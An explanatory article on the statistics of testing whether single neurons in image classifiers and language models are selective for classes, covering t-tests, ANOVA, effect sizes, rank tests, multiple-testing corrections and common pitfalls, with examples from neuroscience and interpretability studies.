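# Testing whether individual neurons are selective for output classes, and the limits of single-unit analysis

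## What does it mean to say that a neuron is selective for a class?

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many small units called neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers it receives. To learn how a network sorts its inputs into categories, researchers often study its neurons one by one. They feed the network a large set of inputs, record a neuron's output for each, group the outputs by category, and compare the group averages using a t-test for two groups or an analysis of variance (ANOVA) for more. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, they call the neuron selective. Some go further and call it a "cat neuron", or say it is specialised for cats. Whether the test supports that stronger claim depends on what "selective" means, and researchers use the word in several senses.

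### A small image classifier

The examples here use an invented network that takes a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. It assigns each photograph to one of ten categories, called its output classes: cat, dog, horse, bird, frog, car, truck, bus, ship or aeroplane.

The neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a neuron as a weighted sum followed by an activation function. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that photograph. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusting the weights a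 little at a time to reduce the error.

The first two layers of the example network are convolutional. Each neuron in them applies the same small set of weights at every position in the photograph and produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Researchers usually count the map as one neuron and take its average over positions as the activation. A layer of 100 ordinary neurons follows, and then the output layer, which has ten neurons, one per class. The network's answer is the class whose output neuron has the highest activation. All the layers between the photograph and the output layer are called hidden layers.

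Training directly pushes the output neuron for "cat" to respond to cats, so we don't need a test to know that it does. Hidden neurons are more interesting because the labels don't specify what each one should respond to.

To study the hidden layer of 100 neurons, a researcher runs 10,000 held-out photographs, 1,000 from each class, through the trained network. This produces a table of activations with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron. A univariate test uses one column at a time and ignores the other 99. The researcher also has to choose whether to group the rows by true label or by the network's answer. The choice affects photographs that the network misclassifies, such as a dog classified as a cat. The examples that follow group by true label.

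### Where the practice came from

Neuroscientists worked this way long before image classifiers existed. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from individual cells in the visual part of a cat's brain and looked for the patterns of light that affected each cell most. They found cells that responded to edges at a particular place in the field of view. The way a cell's firing rate varies with a property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge, became known as the cell's tuning. Describing cells by their tuning became standard practice.

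In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow drew on such findings to propose a "neuron doctrine" for perceptual psychology. He argued that only a small proportion of neurons are active at the higher levels of the brain, and that each active one carries a great deal of information. If so, scientists can learn what the brain represents by testing what individual neurons respond to.

The extreme version of this idea was already known as the "grandmother cell". *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the name to a joke in a lecture that Jerome Lettvin gave at MIT in 1969, about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon who removes the cells that encode a patient's mother and then moves on to study "grandmother cells". The name became a scientific term but was never defined. As Barwich points out, people used it both for a cell that responds to one particular grandmother and for a cell that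 responds to grandmothers in general, and it was unclear whether a voice or a smell should activate the cell as well as a face.

Opponents of the idea favoured a distributed code, in which a pattern of activity over many neurons represents each concept, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many concepts. Under such a code, an observer can learn little from one neuron's activity without also knowing what the others are doing.

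The best-known evidence in the dispute came from people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted brain electrodes to find where the seizures began. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed eight of these patients pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. They recorded 993 units (each the signal of one neuron, or of a few that the electrode cannot separate), and 132 responded to at least one picture. One unit, in the hippocampus, fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures, including a few of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

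In the methods section of that paper, the team warned that a significant ANOVA does not show that a unit's responses are very selective, which is equally true of artificial networks. They ran an ANOVA on each of the 132 responsive units to test whether firing depended on who or what was in the picture, and found a significant effect in 49. To test selectivity, they used a separate analysis that compared a unit's responses to one individual with its false alarms to everything else. A similar number of units (51) passed this second test, but the team did not treat the two methods as interchangeable.

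Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Some units responded to two different individuals, and half an hour with a patient was enough to test only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. Finding an effective picture in so short a time also suggested to them that each cell had more than one. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated from how seldom 1,425 units responded that a typical cell fires for about half a per cent of the things a person can recognise. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, that is about 50 to 150 objects per cell. The estimate assumes that these cells represent objects rather than, for example, how familiar a picture is. Still, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" would probably have responded to dozens of other things that the patient was not shown.

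Whether a neuron counts as selective depends on which inputs are presented, so a limited set can also hide selectivity. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 314 that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name. They note that any of the silent units might have responded if the right picture had been in the set.

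Even when a neuron responds clearly, researchers can disagree about what it responds to. Some researchers have recently proposed that some apparent concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala are "feature neurons", which fire for faces that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject this reading, partly because the study behind it showed each picture only once and used a lenient criterion for a response. They describe a cell that fired for Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in the *Rocky* films, and they attribute this to associations the patient had formed from experience. They may well be right, but the label "Mr. T neuron" would have fitted the data if the patient had never been shown a picture of Lundgren.

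Machine-learning researchers adopted much of this toolkit. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes how they search for the stimulus that most excites an artificial neuron, much as physiologists did with living cells. It also notes that neuroscience concentrated on single neurons partly because recording was hard. In the small classifier, a researcher can read all 100 hidden neurons at once for any photograph and switch any of them off, so there is no need to test them one at a time.

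### Four claims behind one word

Suppose a researcher reports that a hidden neuron in the classifier is "selective for cats". The report could mean any of the following:

1. The neuron's average activation for cats differs from its average for other classes.
2. The neuron detects cats: its activation separates cats from everything else with few misses and few false alarms.
3. The network uses the neuron to answer "cat".
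4. The neuron serves cats and matters little for anything else.

This report uses "class selectivity" only for the difference in averages. A neuron that separates the classes well is called a detector, and a neuron that serves one class and little else is said to show functional specialisation.

Published definitions correspond to different claims on this list. Freiesleben uses "selectivity" for a systematic difference in response between classes, which is the weakest of the four claims. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, use a much stricter definition. They trained small networks with one hidden layer to sort strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten classes, and counted a hidden neuron as selective only if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for the other nine. Usually no more than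 a tenth of the hidden neurons met this criterion, although every network classified its inputs perfectly.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) uses the term in a third way. It studies TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, on records from a hospital emergency department. Its selectivity score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a neuron's associations concentrate on a single diagnosis code. The highest score among statistically significant neurons was 0.73, for congenital malformations. If there were no real association, the probability of a result at least this extreme (the p-value) would be about two in a million. The paper still concludes that it found no grandmother cell, because such a neuron would respond almost exclusively to one concept, and a score of 0.73 is well short of that.

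The four claims are not independent. If nearly every cat image pushes a neuron above some level and almost nothing else does, the neuron's average activations will differ too, so a detector is in practice class-selective. But a class-selective neuron may not be a detector, because the averages can differ while the individual values overlap almost completely. Even a perfect detector may have no effect on the network's answer, since the next layer may give it no weight.

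Researchers test whether a network uses a neuron through ablation. They fix the neuron's activation, usually at zero or at its average, and see what the network then gets wrong. Under Freiesleben's definition of representation, a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering it disturbs the concept's role in the prediction.

Specialisation asks for more again, because a neuron may matter for several classes. It may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Freiesleben discusses one such unit, which Chris Olah and colleagues had examined by generating pictures that excite it strongly. Some of the pictures resemble cat heads, others the fronts of cars, and others the bodies of bees. A researcher who tested that unit only on cats and furniture could easily come away with a cat neuron. (Freiesleben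 doubts that pictures of this kind reveal any settled meaning at all.)

A neuron's average activation can differ between classes even when the other three claims are false. Suppose neuron 17 in the classifier's layer of 100 responds to horizontal edges low in the picture. People photograph cats on sofas and windowsills, so the average for cats is slightly high, at 5.3. Ships average 5.2, aeroplanes 4.8, and the remaining seven classes 5.0 each. Within each class, activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 photographs per class, a t-test of cats against the rest gives a p-value far below one in a billion, so the difference in averages is real.

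The neuron is nearly useless as a cat detector. With a threshold of 5.15, halfway between the cats and the rest, 56% of the cat photographs exceed it, but so do 44% of the others. Because the other photographs are nine times as numerous, only about one in eight of the photographs above the threshold shows a cat, compared with one in ten if photographs were picked at random.

Suppose the weight from neuron 17 to the "cat" output is zero. When a researcher ablates the neuron by holding it at its average, the network recognises as many cats as before but mistakes 60 more ships for aeroplanes. The network was using the neuron to detect a low horizontal edge, which in pictures of ships is the horizon. The p-value reflects a real difference of 0.3 units in average activation, but calling neuron 17 a cat neuron on that basis misdescribes what it does.

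A larger sample would not have prevented the mistake. A t-test or an ANOVA tests only the claim about averages. Judging detection on these photographs requires counting misses and false alarms, which can be done with the same activations and class labels. Those data cannot establish use or specialisation, because they don't record what the network would have answered if the neuron had behaved differently. Grouping the photographs by the network's own answers doesn't solve this, because neuron 17 would still be slightly more active when the network answered "cat", even though it plays no part in that answer.

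## How does the test work, from recorded activations to a list of neurons?

The arithmetic of a selectivity test is simple, but the resulting list of neurons also depends on which inputs researchers use, how they reduce each input to one number per neuron, how they group the inputs, and how they account for running thousands of tests.

### Building the table of activations

The researcher first picks inputs that the network did not see in training. Ideally, inputs from different classes differ only in class. If all the cats appear indoors and all the ships at sea, no test can tell whether a neuron responds to cats or to something else found indoors, such as sofas.

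An ordinary hidden neuron gives one activation per photograph, but a convolutional neuron gives a grid of activations, which researchers can pool into one number by taking the average or the maximum. Suppose the grid is 8 by 8, and the neuron responds to a small bird in one corner with an activation of 8 at four positions and zero at the other 60. The average is 0.5 and the maximum is 8. Averaging dilutes the response to small objects, while the maximum depends on a single position, which may be an outlier. Some researchers don't pool, and instead treat each position as a separate unit. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this to study how image classifiers represent the number of dots in a picture. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known classifier, this gives 43,264 units, whereas averaging over positions would have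 left 256.

Activations from language models also need pooling. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer contains a block called the MLP, with thousands of neurons, and every neuron produces an activation for every token. To get one number per neuron for each sentence, Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, kept only the activation at the final token. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) instead combines the activations at all tokens except padding.

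Researchers disagree about which number to call a neuron's activation. In many recent models, the MLP computes two numbers for each neuron and multiplies them. Tezuka and Inoue use the product, because a neuron has little effect downstream if either number is close to zero, even when the other is large. Other studies use one of the two numbers, so two papers that test the same neuron may be testing different quantities.

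The researcher then sorts the rows of the table by true label.

### The t-test and ANOVA

For two classes, A and B, the usual choice is Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \dfrac{s_B^2}{n_B}}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a class's mean activation, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of inputs. The numerator is the difference in means. The denominator, the standard error, estimates how much that difference would vary from one sample of inputs to the next. Unlike the older Student's t-test, Welch's version doesn't assume that both classes have the same variance, so it suits neurons whose activations vary more for the class that excites them. To compare one class with all the others, the researcher treats the others as class B. Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) use the formula this way in *TopoNets* to score how strongly units in image models prefer one category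 of picture.

For neuron 17 from the small classifier, the difference of 0.3 between cats and the other photographs has a standard error of about 0.033, so t is about 9.

For three or more classes, one-way ANOVA compares all the means at once. It splits the variation in a neuron's activations into two sums of squares:

$$SS_B = \sum_j n_j(\bar{x}_j - \bar{x})^2 \qquad SS_W = \sum_j \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2$$

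The between-group sum, $SS_B$, measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean $\bar{x}$. The within-group sum, $SS_W$, measures how far individual activations $x_{ij}$ lie from the mean of their own class. With $k$ classes and $N$ inputs in all,

$$F = \frac{SS_B/(k-1)}{SS_W/(N-k)} \qquad \eta^2 = \frac{SS_B}{SS_B + SS_W}$$

If all the true class means are equal, F should be close to 1. A large F gives a small p-value. Eta squared ($\eta^2$) is the share of the neuron's variance explained by class, and it runs from 0 to 1.

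Suppose a neuron gives these activations for four inputs from each of three classes:

| Class | Activations | Mean | Squared deviations from class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 6, 7, 8, 7 | 7 | 2 |

The overall mean is 4.67, and the class means differ from it by −1.67, −0.67 and 2.33. Squaring these differences, adding the squares and multiplying by 4, the number of inputs per class, gives $SS_B$ = 34.67. The last column adds up to $SS_W$ = 6. Dividing $SS_B$ by $k-1$ = 2 and $SS_W$ by $N-k$ = 9 gives 17.33 and 0.667, and their ratio is F(2, 9) = 26. The p-value is about 0.0002. Eta squared is 34.67/40.67, or 0.85, so class accounts for 85% of the variation in this neuron's activations.

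Neuron 17 has a similar F and a very different eta squared. Across its ten classes, F(9, 9990) is about 18, but eta squared is only 0.016. The two statistics are linked by

$$\eta^2 = \frac{(k-1)F}{(k-1)F + (N-k)}$$

so with 10,000 photographs a neuron can reach a large F while class explains under 2% of its variance. The formula is also handy for papers that report F and leave out the effect size. *NeuroVolve* (2025), a study of images designed to drive particular brain regions, reports F(4, 320) = 38.67 for a comparison of five sets of images, which works out at an eta squared of 0.33.

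### Finding the class that stands out

A significant F means that at least one class mean differs from another. Emory University's *Analysis of Variance (One-way ANOVA)* points out that it does not show where the difference lies. In the worked example, class C stands out because its activations are high. If every activation $x$ is replaced with $10 - x$, the class means become 7, 6 and 3, and class C stands out because its activations are low, but F is still 26. F would also be 26 if the means were evenly spaced at about 2.6, 4.7 and 6.7 with the same spread inside each class, and then no class would stand out.

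The researcher runs follow-up comparisons to find out which classes differ. Welch's t-tests on the original numbers give p = 0.13 for A against B, 0.002 for B against C and 0.0004 for A against C. Running many such tests raises the risk of a chance result, and ten classes make 45 pairs. Tukey's HSD ("honestly significant difference") test accounts for this by setting one minimum gap between class means for all pairs. In the example, the minimum is about 1.6, so C differs significantly from both A and B, but A and B do not differ significantly. *NeuroVolve* uses this test after its ANOVA.

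Many papers skip the comparisons and name the class with the highest mean. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* defines a unit's preferred number as the peak of its average responses. This method assigns every unit a preference, even when the top two classes are nearly tied.

Two-way ANOVA adds a second property of the inputs. If the photographs are labelled by both animal and background, it tests for an effect of animal, an effect of background, and an interaction, meaning that the effect of animal depends on the background. Researchers have used it to look for units that respond to the number of dots in a picture. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the rule that Nasr and colleagues used. They made 336 pictures with 16 different numbers of dots, in three sets that controlled the dots' appearance in different ways. A unit counted as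 number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither the picture set nor the interaction did. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. If no unit responded to anything, about 1% of them, or some 370, would pass, so chance doesn't explain the result, though what these units have to do with number is disputed.

A unit can pass the second half of that rule, a non-significant effect of picture set, either because it ignores the set or because seven pictures per combination were too few to detect the effect. With more pictures, small effects of the set would become significant, and units would drop off the list without any change in their behaviour.

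### Tests based on ranks

ANOVA and the t-test work best when activations roughly follow a bell curve, or when the sample is large enough that the means do. But neurons often produce zero for most inputs and very large values for a few. Rank tests replace each activation with its rank.

The Mann-Whitney test compares two classes by pairing every input from one with every input from the other and counting the pairs in which the first class has the higher activation. A tie counts as half. In the worked example, C beats A in all 16 pairs, and B beats A in 13 of 16. The Kruskal-Wallis test extends this to several groups. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) describes it as pooling all the observations, ranking them, and adding up the ranks in each group. Classes A, B and C have rank sums of 13, 23 and 42, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

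This result is weaker than the ANOVA result of 0.0002, but outliers affect it much less. Suppose one of class C's activations is 80 instead of 8. The ranks stay the same, so the Kruskal-Wallis result does too. In the ANOVA, the mean of class C jumps to 25, but its variance grows so much that F falls from 26 to 1.4 and the p-value rises to 0.30, so the difference between the classes is no longer significant.

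Rank tests, however, ignore how strong a response is, so they can miss a neuron that responds enormously to one cat in a hundred and normally otherwise. They also test a slightly different claim, that activations for one class tend to be higher, which can be true even when the means are equal. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) applies both rank tests to neurons in GPT2-XL, an older language model, but only to the 100 tokens that activate each neuron most on average. Its results therefore describe differences among those tokens and can't show how the neuron responds to ordinary text.

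### Thousands of tests

Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and none of them distinguishes the classes. At a threshold of p < 0.05, about 205 will pass by chance. If a researcher picks out the best ten and describes them, their selectivity will look convincing even though it is noise.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 4,096 neurons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000012. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the layer below 5%, but it excludes many neurons with real differences.

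The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the proportion of false positives on the list, called the false discovery rate. It works as follows:

1. Sort the 4,096 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 0.05 × 1/4,096, the second with 0.05 × 2/4,096, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the order that is at or below its own threshold.
4. Keep that neuron and all the neurons before it.

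Suppose the 300th p-value is 0.0035, below its threshold of 0.0037, and no later p-value meets its own threshold. The list then has 300 neurons, including any earlier ones that missed their own thresholds. On average, at most 5% of such a list are false positives, or about 15 neurons here. This guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Neurons in one layer share their inputs, so it's safer to treat the 5% as approximate.

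Researchers can use the two corrections side by side. *Wavelet Scattering Transform for Interpretable Schizophrenia Biomarker Discovery and Classification* (2026) tests thousands of features of brain recordings, taking its main list from Benjamini-Hochberg and using Bonferroni to mark the strongest results. With either method, researchers need to count every test. Comparing each of ten classes with the rest takes 40,960 tests for the layer, or over 1.3 million across 32 such layers.

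Correction removes chance results but does little to remove tiny real differences. With 1,000 photographs of cats and 9,000 other photographs, the smallest difference that passes at p < 0.05 is about 0.07 standard deviations. A Bonferroni correction for 4,096 neurons raises this threshold to about 0.15, and neuron 17, with a difference of 0.3, still passes easily.

The last step is usually to report the share of neurons that passed, which needs a baseline for comparison. Cho and colleagues found that 5.7% of AlexNet's units were number-selective after training, compared with 7.7% before training. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model built for Tamil, uses a simpler criterion than a significance test. It counts a neuron as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of the 20 tokens that activate it most come from Tamil-script passages. In one version of the model, 44% of active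 neurons met this criterion, compared with 14% in each of three Gemma 4 models from Google and 2.5% in a Gemma model with random weights. The random-weight figure is a useful baseline because half of the test passages were in Tamil script, so some neurons were bound to pass by chance. The paper notes that its measure does not show that a neuron serves only one language.

Some studies set no minimum score for counting a neuron as selective. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) ranks neurons by a selectivity score and keeps the top 1% for each culture. This makes it easy to compare scoring methods fairly, but the list is the same length whether or not the model contains any culture-sensitive neurons.

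### Where the variation comes from

Ronald Fisher popularised ANOVA a century ago for experiments that compared treatment groups. *A One-Way ANOVA Tutorial* (Ostwald, 2025) describes ANOVA's traditional purpose as separating variation due to the experimenter's manipulation from variation due to unsystematic sources. In a brain, the unsystematic variation includes noise in the neuron itself, because a cell rarely fires exactly the same way when a patient sees the same picture twice.

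A trained network usually has no such noise. Given the same photograph twice, it produces the same activations, apart from rounding error. Language models often pick their next word at random, but their activations for a fixed piece of text do not vary. All the variation within a class therefore comes from the researcher's choice of inputs. The p-value concerns what would happen with a fresh sample of photographs from the same source. If only the photographs already tested are of interest, no inference is needed, because the class means can be compared directly.

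This gives researchers a lot of influence over the result, often without their noticing. Suppose the inputs in the worked example had been more varied, so that the activations were 1, 3, 5 and 3 for class A, 2, 4, 6 and 4 for class B, and 5, 7, 9 and 7 for class C. The class means are the same as before, but F drops from 26 to 6.5 and eta squared from 0.85 to 0.59. A researcher who uses only studio photographs of each class will get larger values of both than one who uses holiday photographs.

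Near-duplicates cause a different problem: they raise F without adding information. If every input in the original example appears four times, F rises from 26 to 130, while eta squared stays at 0.85. Real data sets contain milder versions of this, such as several crops of one photograph or hundreds of tokens from one article, so the researcher has to decide what counts as one independent observation. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) counts each random seed (one separate run) as a single observation at each point tested, and applies Benjamini-Hochberg where it runs the test at several layers.

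The 10,000 photographs all went through one trained classifier, so they also can't support claims about networks in general. To claim that classifiers of this kind develop cat-selective neurons, the researcher has to train several and treat each one as a single observation.

### True labels or the network's own answers

So far the groups have followed the true labels. If the researcher groups photographs by the network's answer instead, activations near the output will almost inevitably differ between groups, because the network computes its answer from them. The clearest case is the output neuron for "cat". The network calls a photograph a cat when this neuron has the highest activation in its layer, so the neuron would pass the test even if the weights were random.

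Hidden neurons close to the output have the same problem in a weaker form. For example, a layer might have 100 neurons whose activations are pure noise. The network adds them up with equal weights and answers "cat" for the 10% of photographs with the highest totals. Because each neuron contributes a little to the total, each is on average about 0.2 standard deviations more active when the answer is "cat". With 10,000 photographs, that difference gives a t of nearly 6 and a p-value below one in ten million. Practically all 100 neurons would pass, even after a Bonferroni correction, although none of them carries any information about cats. If the photographs were grouped by true label instead, about five neurons would pass at p < 0.05, and probably none after correction.

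Grouping by the classifier's answer is still right for some purposes. A researcher who wants to know why the classifier mistakes some dogs for cats can compare the dogs it got wrong with the dogs it got right. This comparison finds differences in activation that correlate with the mistake. A difference in the last hidden layer is expected, but one in an early layer is more informative because it need not have affected the answer.

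A third option is to keep only the inputs that the network classifies correctly, so that the label and the network's answer match. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* does this, recording neurons only while the model correctly identifies the emotion in a piece of speech. This filter keeps misclassified inputs from blurring the differences between groups, but it doesn't remove the problem with the noise neurons. Among the photographs that the noise network happened to classify correctly, those labelled "cat" still have high totals. The filter also excludes the hard cases, which probably makes the classes look further apart than they are.

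### Two studies of language models

Tezuka and Inoue combined ANOVA with an effect-size threshold. They propose that a multilingual model moves text from the input language's region of its activation space into a shared, largely English region, then back in the later layers. A "transfer neuron" helps with either move. To find these neurons, they measured how much closer each neuron's contribution, on its own, brought the model's internal state to the centre of the target region. For Japanese, Dutch, Korean and Italian, they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each move.

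Tezuka and Inoue tested for selectivity only after this. They used 1,000 sentences in each of the four languages and in English, and compared the target language with the other four together. OpenStax's *The F Distribution and the F Ratio* explains that an ANOVA with two groups, like this one, is equivalent to Student's t-test, with F equal to t squared. About 80 to 95% of the transfer neurons were significant at p < 0.05. They take this as further support for their analysis, but with 5,000 sentences a neuron can reach p < 0.05 with an eta squared of only 0.0008.

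Their effect sizes are much more useful. They required p < 0.05 and an eta squared above 0.1, which they call a meaningful correlation, or above 0.25, a moderately strong one. On 5,000 sentences, a neuron with an eta squared of 0.1 has an F of about 555, so any neuron that meets the eta squared threshold also meets the p-value condition. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, the neurons for the move out had eta squared values of 0.16 to 0.25, depending on the language. For the move in, the value was 0.16 for Japanese and only 0.03 to 0.05 for the other three languages. A Mann-Whitney test gave results very similar to the ANOVA.

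The shares that passed the joint thresholds are less reliable. The paper gives identical figures for a second analysis that grouped the sentences by language family, so one set must be a mistake, probably the one for single languages. Of the Dutch neurons for the move in, 30% are above 0.1 in that set and 9.4% are above 0.25. Their average would then be at least 0.044, but the paper gives 0.03.

Tezuka and Inoue also ablated the neurons for the move in (0.2% of the model's neurons) by setting them to zero. On factual questions that Llama 3 had answered reasonably well, its score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Ablating random neurons from the same layers lowered the score by at most 0.04. The neurons for Italian and Dutch had the lowest eta squared, so in this case the least selective neurons had the largest effect on performance.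 Part of the loss may be general damage, since the same ablation made Llama 3 produce gibberish when asked to write freely.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, used a chi-squared test, which compares counts instead of activations. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For each sentence, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's prediction, and marked the top 5% of neurons in each layer. They then grouped the results by the part of speech of the predicted word, and for each group kept the 100 neurons in each layer that were most often in the top 5%.

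The chi-squared test then removed neurons that contributed about equally to everything. Their 2,400 sentences consisted of roughly 1,000 for nouns, 1,000 for verbs, 250 for adjectives and 150 for adverbs. A neuron that made the top 5% for half of them, regardless of part of speech, should have counts of about 500, 500, 125 and 75. The test statistic adds up the squared differences from these expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

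$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Suppose the observed counts are 480, 490, 150 and 80. The statistic is 6.3, below the 7.8 needed for p < 0.05 with four categories, so the neuron fails the test.

Saki Norouzi and colleagues also tried a second version of the test, which includes the sentences where the neuron did not make the top 5%. The same neuron gets 12.7 on this version and passes. The second statistic is always larger, by a factor that grows with how often the neuron makes the top 5%, so the first version gave a shorter list, which they chose to use.

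Of 6,623 candidates, 5,228 passed. The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests, but only about 330 would pass by chance. A bigger concern is that the same sentences were used to pick the candidates and to test them. A neuron that was often in the top 5% for adverbs by chance was more likely both to become a candidate and to pass.

When Saki Norouzi and colleagues switched off all 5,228 neurons, the predicted word's part of speech changed 41% of the time on average, compared with 3.6% when they switched off an equal number of random neurons. They conclude that some neurons are functionally specialised for grammar. The ablation shows that the model uses these neurons, but the researchers had chosen them for their large contribution to its predictions, so they were likely to matter more than random ones. Neurons that contributed just as much but failed the chi-squared test would have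 been a better comparison. Because the ablation removed the neurons for all four parts of speech together, it could not show whether the "noun" neurons matter more for nouns than for verbs.

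## When can a significant result mislead?

A small p-value is evidence only against the possibility that a neuron's true class means are equal and the observed difference arose by chance from the inputs the researcher sampled. This holds only if the inputs are independent and the researcher has accounted for every test. A significant result can also mislead when the difference is real, because the difference may be tiny or may come from something other than the class.

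### Many tests and large samples

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested a great many places and did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and summarised each layer's activity as a set of components. Some of these correlated with whether the review was positive at p < 0.05. According to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive a standard correction.

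The tests to correct for include those in analyses the researcher tried but did not report. Someone who tries three ways of pooling activations in each of 32 layers and reports the combination that looked best has run 96 analyses, each with thousands of tests.

Collecting more inputs doesn't change the share of unresponsive neurons that pass at p < 0.05, which stays at 5%. It does raise the share of barely responsive neurons that pass. Suppose that class explains half a per cent of a neuron's variance, so eta squared is 0.005. With 10,000 photographs in ten classes,

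$$F = \frac{0.005/9}{0.995/9990} \approx 5.6$$

and the p-value is about one in ten million, small enough to survive a Bonferroni correction for any ordinary layer. If the whole effect comes from cats, their mean is about 0.24 standard deviations above the rest, and a random cat photograph has a higher activation than a random other photograph 57% of the time. With the same eta squared, F would be about 56 for 100,000 photographs and 0.55 for 1,000, which is nowhere near significant. The neuron is equally selective in all three cases.

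Running photographs through a network takes little compute, so researchers can make N almost as large as they like. Pictures of cats and ships differ in so many ways that a neuron that responds to anything will rarely have exactly the same mean activation for both. With enough photographs, nearly every such neuron will show a significant difference, and the share that does will depend more on the sample size than on the network.

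Eta squared doesn't grow with sample size in this way, but it tends to be too high in small samples. For a neuron whose activation is unrelated to class, the sample value averages $(k-1)/(N-1)$ with $k$ classes and $N$ photographs. With ten classes, that is 0.0009 for 10,000 photographs but 0.09 for 100, so an eta squared of 0.09 from 100 photographs is what noise alone would produce on average.

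In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues reported significance and effect size separately and found that they sometimes led to different conclusions. They sorted the neurons of image classifiers into groups, switched off each group, and compared the damage with that from switching off 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Their groups were among the most damaging more often than chance would explain. Yet in some cases the average group did no more damage than the average random one. This can happen if only a few of the groups matter a great deal.

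### Tokens and image patches that are not independent

Suppose a researcher compares a language model's neurons on legal and medical text, using 500 articles and 200 tokens from each. That gives 100,000 activations per neuron, but tokens from one article share a topic and a style. The standard formula for the number of independent observations that such a sample is worth is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

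where $m$ is the number of tokens per article and $\rho$ is the correlation between activations from the same article. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 100,000 tokens are worth about 9,100 independent ones. A t-test that treats all of them as independent uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of 3.3. Among neurons with no real difference between legal and medical text, about 55% would then pass at p < 0.05.

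The simplest remedy is to reduce each article to one number per neuron. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this for sentences in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, keeping only a neuron's highest activation in each one. The same applies to images. Treating each position in an 8 by 8 feature map as an observation turns 10,000 photographs into 640,000 data points, and neighbouring points come from overlapping parts of the same photograph.

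### Neurons that are mostly silent

The p-value from an ANOVA can be badly wrong for a neuron that outputs zero for nearly every input, even with a large sample. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for ten of the 10,000 photographs and zero for the rest. Seven of the ten show frogs, and the other three come from three different classes. F is 4.7 and the p-value is about three in a million, which passes a Bonferroni correction for 4,096 neurons.

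If the ten photographs had fallen into classes at random, though, some class would have received at least seven of them about nine times in 100,000, which is nearly 30 times the p-value. In a layer of 4,096 such neurons, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in three instead of the intended 5%. A Kruskal-Wallis test gives almost the same p-value, because 9,990 of the photographs are tied.

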